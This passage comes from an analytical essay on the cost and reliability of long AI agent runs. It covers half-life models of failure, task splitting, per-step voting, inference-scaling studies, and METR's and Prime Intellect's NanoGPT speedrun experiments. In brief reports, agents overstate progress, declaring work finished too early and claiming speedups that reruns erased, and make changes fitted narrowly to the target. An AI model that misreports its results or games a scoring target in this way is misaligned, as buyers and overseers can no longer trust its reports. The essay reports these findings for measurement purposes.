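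A better test would give several generations of models the same tasks, from an hour to several weeks long, in the same harness. Each agent would know its budget from the start, and the budgets would be fixed fractions of the human cost, such as 1/32, a quarter and the full amount. The testers would record the cost of failures and checking as well as successes. Redwood would be right if the horizon at 1/32 of the human cost kept pace with the horizon at the full cost, and Ord would be right if it fell further behind with each generation.

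In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a related measure called the expenditure horizon, for problems where a score tracks progress, such as making a program run faster. It is the budget at which a human's progress catches up with that of an agent given the same amount to spend. If an agent's expenditure horizon is $5,000, the agent makes more progress than a person on budgets below that amount, but a buyer with more to spend may do better to hire the person.

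## The case that errors, more than prices, set the limit

A successful run may cost little, but fewer runs succeed as tasks get longer. Some researchers think mistakes will make very long runs impractical well before price does. If an agent goes wrong on the first day and carries on for three more, the buyer usually gets nothing useful, however cheap the tokens were.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this decline. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, with the task's length measured in human time. Then

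P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the time a human needs for the task and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord calls T the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

The formula fits a task with many steps that must all succeed. If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of each step's chance of success. The formula also implies that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, since any failed step ruins the whole task.

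To find the longest task an agent can do with a chance of success p, we solve the formula for t:

t = T × log₂(1/p)

For p = 80% this gives 0.32T, and for p = 99% it gives 0.0145T. An agent with a 40-hour horizon could therefore do tasks of about 13 hours with 80% reliability, but only about 35 minutes with 99% reliability. Raising the required reliability from 99% to 99.9% divides the length by about ten.

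METR's time horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote. At that rate, AI reaches 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about a year after it reaches 50%, and 99% about four years after it reaches 50%. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, the gap between 50% and 99% shrinks to about 22 months.

METR's original data showed the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Optimists about long runs can cite this as evidence that reliability is improving as fast as task length. The half-life model predicts the same pattern, because halving the failure rate doubles every horizon. The limit is also rising faster than Ord expected. A seven-month doubling from the longest horizon at the start of 2026 would have reached 40 hours in autumn 2027, about a year after METR reported tasks of roughly that length. However, if the trends stay parallel, the ratio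 between the horizons stays the same, so a buyer who needs 99% reliability will always be limited to tasks far shorter than the 50% horizon.

### Repeating the whole task or only one part

An agent attempting a task five times as long as its horizon has a 2^(−5), or 1 in 32, chance of success. A buyer who repeats the whole task until it works therefore pays for 32 attempts on average. If one attempt costs $500, a success costs $16,000, even if checking the results is free.

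Now suppose the buyer cuts the task into five equal parts, checks each one perfectly before starting the next, and repeats only a part that fails. Each part is as long as the horizon, so an attempt at it succeeds half the time, and the buyer needs two attempts per part on average. At $100 per attempt, the five parts cost an average of $1,000. That is twice the price of a single attempt at the whole task, instead of 32 times.

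With n equal parts, the runs cost 2^(t/nT) times the price of one full attempt, and the buyer pays for n × 2^(t/nT) checks. The table applies these formulas to the $500 task, assuming each check costs $20.

| Number of parts | Cost of the runs | Average number of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 32 | $16,640 |
| 5 | $1,000 | 10 | $1,200 |
| 10 | $707 | 14 | $990 |
| 20 | $595 | 24 | $1,070 |

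Splitting the task into smaller parts eventually costs more in checks than it saves in retries. If each check cost $200, splitting it into five parts would be cheapest, at $3,000, and two-thirds of that would be spent on checks.

Splitting a long run into parts works only if someone can tell at the end of each part whether it is right. A programmer can test one function before an agent writes the next. But a bad design choice in the first part may look fine until it causes trouble in the fourth, and then the buyer has to pay to have the earlier parts redone.

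The same arithmetic supports the claim that cheaper inference can't remove the limit that errors set. Suppose an attempt costs c for each hour of human work in the task, a person charges w an hour, and the buyer repeats whole tasks with free checks. The agent is then cheaper than the person when

t < T × log₂(w/c)

At Redwood's ratio of 3%, w/c is about 33, and the agent is cheaper on tasks up to five times as long as its horizon. Making inference ten times cheaper would add only 3.3 horizons to that limit, raising it to 8.4, while doubling the horizon would double the limit at any price. If a person also has to review every attempt, and a review takes a fifth as long as doing the task, the limit is 2.3 horizons even when inference is free.

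This is a good argument against repeating whole tasks, but it doesn't apply when the work can be split cleanly into parts. If each part is as long as the horizon, an agent's runs cost 2c per hour of human work, so the total cost grows in proportion to the task's length, as a person's pay does. A price cut then lowers the total by the same percentage.

### How well the model fits

Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, even though it describes each agent with one number instead of two. But the measured 80% horizons were shorter than the half-life model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.32. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, 0.18 of its 50% horizon.

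In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. We can write it as

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is the half-life model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Most were around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was 0.37.

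The table compares three curves for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of success on a 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life (k = 1) | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 1 in 32 |
| Weibull (k = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 1 in 6 |
| METR's logistic curve (b = 1) | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 1 in 6 |

The Weibull curve predicts more success on very long tasks than the half-life model does, but it also predicts that tasks must be much shorter for an agent to be highly reliable. METR's data can't show which curve is right, because the curves differ mainly at the extremes, where there are few results. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons, which matter for much useful work, are "deeply uncertain".

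People also fail more often on long tasks. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the testers differed in ability and mostly the best ones succeeded on the longest tasks.

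A similar mixture, of tasks instead of people, could explain the agents' curves. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Nearly all its successes on 100-hour tasks come from the second group, so its average success rate falls more slowly around that length, even though its risk of failing stays constant during each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve alone can't rule out a risk that rises as an agent works. Zhao also looked for a falling risk in METR's repeated runs and found no sign of one. The results suggested a rising risk for some of the strongest models, but only under assumptions that Zhao's own experiments show can fail.

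If an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, a buyer who splits a task among fresh agents loses that benefit. Without checks, five fresh agents would complete the 200-hour task once in 32 attempts, while one agent with k = 0.6 would complete it once in six. With a perfect check after each part, splitting is still cheaper, because only failed parts need repeating. The expected price is twice that of one attempt at the whole task, compared with about six times for a single agent.

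### Accuracy over many steps

Controlled experiments can show directly whether accuracy changes during a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needed no planning. Each model received a list pairing words with numbers. At every turn it received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has a 50% chance of a perfect run of

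ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore make a model reliable on tasks ten times as long.

The accuracy of individual steps also fell during the runs. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well after a long history of correct answers, but still did worse after a history of wrong ones.

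Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering removed this effect. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were spread evenly, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. These models are more than a year old, so the figures understate what current ones can do. They also show that the limit set by errors depends partly on price, because a buyer can pay for more reasoning tokens and get fewer mistakes.

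Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of small calculations, either 24 or 48 steps long, and the first 24 steps were identical in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when Zhao doubled the chain from 48 steps to 96.

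Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task. The model's failure rate fell back to that of the short version. This is encouraging for splitting long runs, but both models are small, the task involved no tools, and the new task started from a result known to be correct.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that the chance of success is rⁿ, where r is the reliability of one step and n is the number of steps. In 10,664 runs by nine small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, this curve fitted better than two alternatives for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

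The study's numbers don't support using the law to predict long runs. Mittal's average for r is 0.61, which gives a 2% chance of success after eight steps and almost none after 100. Mittal's projections, supposedly from the same formula, are 42% and 24%. No single value of r could produce both figures, though an average over very different models and tasks could. The law also assumes constant accuracy, but accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of the long runs to 44% in the last third.

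The study's one real agent task, which required following a hidden chain of links with a tool, also gave irregular results. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with sixteen, where the law would predict 76%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better with sixteen links (33%) than with four (7%). All nine models did badly at sixteen links, but we can't use these results to calculate how a current agent would do after thousands of steps.

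Mittal also found that success fell faster with length when the model received a shortened history, but Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped models that did not reason before answering. Both results make sense if shortening the history helps when it removes old mistakes and hurts when it removes something the model still needs. Compacting the history during a long run can remove either.

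How well a model performs can depend more on the kind of work than on its length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. They used two harnesses and three runs per task, with 23,392 runs completed in total. Each run earned partial credit for the subtasks it finished. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, such as merging data files or finding contradictions between policies, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

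So a model has no single half-life across all its work. A company that processes documents may be able to lengthen its runs with little loss, while one that writes software would see many more failures. Khanal and colleagues also found that a harness that added a memory of earlier steps did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and lowered some of them.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

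The half-life model treats every mistake as fatal, but agents repair some of theirs, as OpenAI's coding agent did during its 25-hour run. If an agent repairs a share c of the mistakes that would otherwise ruin a task, its rate of fatal mistakes falls to (1 − c) of what it was, and its horizon grows to

T / (1 − c)

An agent that learns to repair 90% of such mistakes can therefore handle tasks ten times as long, even if it makes mistakes just as often. METR's measured horizons already reflect the repairs that agents make, so better repair may partly explain why those horizons have grown.

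An agent can fix only the mistakes it notices. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, and looked for the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run. If spending were spread evenly over a $100,000 run, the buyer would pay another $82,000 after that point.

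In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the mistake, such as a search result or a message from another agent, appeared in the record before the run ended. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but none of the responses fully removed the mistake. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

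Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

Retrying from a saved point would not have rescued most of these runs. Wang and colleagues thought that going back to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They also thought that an independent judge, reading the evidence the agents had ignored, could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the agents with such a judge.

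These results don't show how often agents recover, because the study left out successful runs. In addition, a language model did the analysis, and no person checked its labels. The researchers did compare its results with labels that people had already given to 88 of the runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases.

Mistakes are also harder to notice in ordinary work than in tasks with automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. An agent that fixes every failure its tests reveal may still deliver work that a client would reject.

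### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that an unreliable model can finish an extremely long task if the harness corrects errors at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

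Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, covered a single move. The prompt held the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The harness discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then made that move and began the next one with a fresh call. The system completed all the moves without an error.

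Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with only one wrong answer. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. If the model errs once in 1,000 moves, it has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without voting. A lead of two votes gives it about a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%. Nearly every move needs only three calls, so this reliability costs about three times as much as asking once per move.

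The required lead rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The cost of a task with s steps is therefore proportional to s × ln(s), far less than the exponential cost of repeating whole tasks. The vote also replaces a check, so nobody has to know the right answer.

But the puzzle is an unusually favorable case. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every step was small, with one correct answer that the model nearly always found. Few long projects divide into steps like that, and deciding how to divide them is often the hard part. Voting also lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each call, requiring a lead of three votes reduces that chance to 23%. Even in the puzzle, one awkward move took 18 rounds of voting.

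### Tasks that fail every time

The half-life model and the hope that retries will succeed both assume that failures are partly a matter of luck. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and another third never, which suggests that many failures are not a matter of luck. If every run had had an even chance of success, all six runs would have succeeded on only one task in 64 and failed on another one in 64.

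Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Zhao notes that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of retail customer service in which GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of the tasks eight times out of eight. If attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have done so on 2% of them.

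Suppose a buyer allows up to five attempts at each task and can check the results for free. If the model has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it completes 97% of them, with an average of 1.9 attempts per task. If it always solves a third of the tasks, has a 50% chance per attempt on another third, and never solves the rest, it completes only 66%, with an average of 2.6 attempts, and 63% of the spending goes on tasks it can't do.

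A model with a 10% chance of succeeding at a task will fail six times in a row more than half the time, so six failures don't prove that the task is impossible for it. But each failure is a reason to lower the estimated chance of success, so a buyer should usually stop retrying much sooner than the average success rate would suggest. Splitting the task may still help by showing which part the model can't do. If that part is essential, the buyer needs a person, a new approach or a better model.

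## How far more computing time can stand in for a better model

A buyer whose model keeps failing at a task can raise the budget or wait for a better model. Supporters of very long runs expect a larger budget to help a lot, while Ord expects each gain to cost many times more than the last. Several groups have measured these returns, and some results show roughly how many months of model progress a larger budget is worth.

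### Curves of score against spending

On many tests, an agent's score rises roughly with the logarithm of the money or tokens it spends, as in the o1 chart in Ord's essay for Forethought. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so later points take far more money or tokens than earlier ones.

AlphaCode, an early DeepMind system for programming contests, is an extreme example. It solved almost no problems with one try and over 15% with 1,000 tries, but roughly doubling that score, to over 30%, took a million tries, according to figures that METR quotes in a review of how scores rise with more tries.

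A new model can improve on an old one in two ways. It may solve the same tasks at, say, a tenth of the price, in which case the old model can match it with ten times the budget. Or it may solve tasks that the old model would fail on any budget. METR sees some evidence that new models mostly improve in the second way, because they help most when spending is high.

### Early exchange rates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provided one of the first estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute. It found that, for programs trained to play the game Hex, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much inference compute. In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed several techniques for language models and other systems, and concluded that developers could typically cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much inference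 compute. Ord's later estimate from OpenAI's o1 charts was much more favorable to inference: 100 times as much inference compute improved performance as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

None of these rates holds without limit. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew across four orders of magnitude. But where no automatic test could identify the right answer, the usual ways of choosing one, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* similarly argued that o1's accuracy would keep rising with the logarithm of compute as long as an outside check could recognise the right answer.

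### Larger budgets on the same tasks

In March 2026 AISI and the security firm Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while models from before November 2025 gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

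These budgets were large for a test, but the runs cost little. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100.

AISI also found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a very small budget almost no run succeeds, and with a very large one much of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. On a log-linear curve, if each run uses its whole budget and checking is free, we can calculate where the cost is lowest. It is the point where

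chance of success = 1.44 × gain per doubling

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, about 5.4 percentage points, then a budget of about 3 million tokens, with an 8% chance of success, uses the fewest tokens per success. At that budget, each success takes about 37 million tokens on average, compared with 167 million at the 50-million-token budget.

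This favors many short runs, but only if every task has some chance of success at the small budget. The 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens had no chance at that budget. Long runs also become cheaper per success if checking each run costs $200. If the 50-million-token run costs $10 and the 2-million-token run costs 40 cents, a success, including checks, costs $700 with the long runs and about $4,000 with the short ones.

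Hacking tasks suit long runs because the agent can see whether an attack worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the result extends to other work. The study gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger computing budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and added AISI's data on two sets of hacking tasks. The harness condensed the record when it grew too long and allowed up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

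| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
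| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Gains in software were small partly because budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so most of the benefit comes before the usual limit. TerminalBench scores were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models. Extra tokens were more clearly wasted on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual 16,000. AISI suggests that extra compute helps little where an agent can't check its own work.

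Most failed runs ended with tokens left because the model had stopped producing new ideas. The harness ended a run once the model had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Among the runs that failed even with feedback on whether each answer was right, this happened in 86% on FrontierMath, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of these runs, 39%, used up the token budget.

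Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Further attempts raised the score by 25 points when the harness showed models whether they were right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a buyer, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, including one the model later abandoned. Without an answer key, a buyer would often not know which answer to use.

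McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget among ten shorter attempts. This raised the share of tasks with at least one right answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath the average rose slightly, but three of the newest models did better with one long attempt. That result fits the threshold argument for long runs, though 12 problems are too few to be conclusive.

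### Budgets are worth more to newer models

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts on six of the benchmarks. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six, solved tasks more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on four. An older model with a larger budget usually couldn't keep up, because the improvement came mostly from solving new tasks. It could have kept up if newer models had only used fewer tokens.

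AISI's longest hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, but a large budget wasn't enough by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress early, while the newer Mythos Preview completed most of the steps on average.

AISI's time horizons suggest that, on hacking tasks, a twentyfold increase in the token limit improves performance about as much as roughly a year of model progress. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14. AISI had earlier found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller limit. At that rate, a sevenfold gain takes about 13 months.

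An older model gains less from the same increase in token budget. The horizon also grows about 60% faster from one model to the next when AISI measures it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A larger budget and a better model therefore each help more when combined with the other.

Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew in proportion to the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. This agrees with Redwood's finding that agents' costs stay at a steady fraction of human pay. AISI also gives rough totals of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise much faster than its formula allows, so they are a poor basis for a budget.

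Averages like these can't show how the chance of solving one hard problem changes with the amount of compute. After verifying the first proof, OpenAI (2026) had its models try the unit distance problem again with different amounts of inference compute and charted how often they succeeded. Such a chart can show whether attempts with little compute succeed rarely or never, which the threshold argument depends on. But a model had already solved this problem, which was chosen from a larger set of Erdős problems. For an unsolved problem, nobody knows in advance whether any amount of compute would raise the chance of success above zero.

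### Agents against people on the NanoGPT speedrun

A buyer also needs to know when to stop paying an agent and hire a person. METR designed its expenditure horizon for this purpose and first applied it in July 2026 to the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips.

The contest began in May 2024 with a training time of about 45 minutes. By April 2026, 82 records had brought the time below two minutes, and agents had set four of the recent ones, according to METR (2026). Some of the improvements, including a training method called Muon, have since spread to much larger models.

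To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These took about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every record. It settled on 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded up to $2,500. It estimated that the labor for all 82 records cost about $250,000.

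The true cost of the human work could be much higher. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, which people may not remember well, and METR left out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some records. It also left out what the two contributors spent on computing, but this was about $3,000 to $4,000 each across 25 records, which adds less than a tenth to the cost of their time.

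METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including tokens and the use of 32 H100s. The harness had to prompt the agents to continue because they often declared the work finished after little effort. Training times vary by chance, so METR later reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

These checks eliminated all the gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had reported. Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimated that spending $10,000 on people would have made it about 4% faster.

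The agents did better at smaller budgets. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0, and the other four models ranged from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. A buyer with less than $3,300 to spend would therefore have gained more from Opus 4.8 than from a person.

### Why agents lead early and fall behind later

An agent may beat a person on a $1,000 budget, but ten such runs don't beat a person on $10,000. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, so a second agent finds the low branches already bare. People pick more slowly but can keep going.

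Suppose an agent finds improvements worth 1.2% for its first $1,000 and nothing after that. A person would need $3,000 to find the same 1.2%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. But the buyer should stop the agent at $1,000 and then hire a person, which saves $2,000. If agents became ten times cheaper, the agent's 1.2% would cost $100 and the saving would rise to $2,900, but the horizon would still be $3,000.

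This is why METR doubts that a more efficient harness would have changed its results much. Experiments took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs, probably because the agents had constant access to the chips and used them wastefully. Cheaper experiments would have produced the same gains sooner without adding many new ones. However, the real curves were less abrupt than the one in the example. The newer models kept improving, roughly with the logarithm of their spending, into the thousands of dollars.

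The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work is cheap, people overtake Opus 4.8 when it has gained only 0.12%, but if it is expensive, they don't catch up until they have matched nearly all of the model's 1.5% gain, which would cost $14,400. METR expected the ranking of models to hold even if its estimate of human cost was wrong, but GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead if human work costs $1,000 per 1% gain.

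METR also asked the contest's maintainer which of Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's changes were good enough to adopt. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 per 1% of speedup, the acceptable changes from Opus 4.8 were worth about $2,250.

The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's new way of loading the training data, which saved 0.4%. The agent found it by measuring how long each training step took. The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached it. Most of the accepted changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought would be less useful for other models.

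The speedrun may be harder for agents than other problems, because agents had already made some of the easy improvements before METR's starting point. But the developers may have trained their models on the contest, which would make the agents look better than they are. METR tested agents only by themselves, and a person using an agent may do better than either alone.

### Newer models on a related contest

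The Decoder noted that METR's study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The AI company Prime Intellect has tested all three on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the training method. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600.

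The table shows each model's best run, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 got further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three or GPT-5.6 Sol did in six. Its progress then slowed. It removed 280 steps on the first day but needed nearly eight more days to remove another 284. Its run used about 1,670 chip-hours, which would cost about $4,200 at $2.50 an hour, not including tokens.

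The models had similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, sometimes one caused by their own programming error. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 also began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. Better models got more out of each experiment, which kept their longer runs useful.

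Fable 5's 17% reduction in steps isn't directly comparable to the 1.5% in METR's study. METR's agents started close to the human record, while Prime Intellect's started far behind it, with many known improvements still to find. The models may also have remembered some of these improvements from training, a concern that led METR to discard its own runs from an older starting point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best after 24 hours, so the longest runs were also the most promising. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

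An earlier experiment on the same contest shows how much agents can gain from human ideas. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the spring. They used about 14,000 chip-hours, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990 at the time. But people intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress, and the agents could read other contestants' entries. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline. Opus 4.7 also kept stopping to ask for instructions, which left its first run idle for about 22 hours.

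### Experiments on fresh problems

The most favorable evidence for agents comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which compared models with 24 human experts on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing the best training text from a large, messy collection. The experts and models only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent running Opus 4.8 wrote all the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

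Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem and measured how much chip time a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. When a model didn't reach the expert's score, they compared the two at the model's final score. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, including chips, while the human attempts cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

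This doesn't contradict METR's result. Opus 4.8, METR's best performer, had a multiplier of 0.84 here, so it was slightly less efficient than the best experts. The problems were new, with plenty of easy improvements left, and 40 hours on one chip costs only about $100. According to the apple-picking comparison, agents should do well in these conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn did not give the agents $9,123 each, so we can't tell whether Opus 5.5 would have increased its lead or stopped finding improvements.

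The models' solutions mostly combined known methods. A language model judging a sample of 540 of them found none with a truly new component. It found none among the experts' solutions either, though 8% of those changed a known method in some important way. The agents also depended on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, but much real research has no clear score.

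Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. Log-linear returns would explain the difference, because a model that needs half as much compute as its predecessor would gain only as many points as doubling the budget would add. Newer models also make better use of the last part of the budget. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1 runs improved their result, compared with 21% of GPT-5 runs.

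TasteVal also compares the gains from longer thinking time with those from model progress. On six of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while each experiment ran, until the model had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It predicted results more often, read more of the literature and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, equivalent to about 1.4 months of model progress at the current rate, and the total cost rose by 53%.

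The confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. At best, it brought Opus 5.0 roughly level with Opus 5.5, but running Opus 5.0 this way cost 42% more, so a buyer with access to Opus 5.5 would have had no reason to pay for it.

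## What it costs to check and supervise the work

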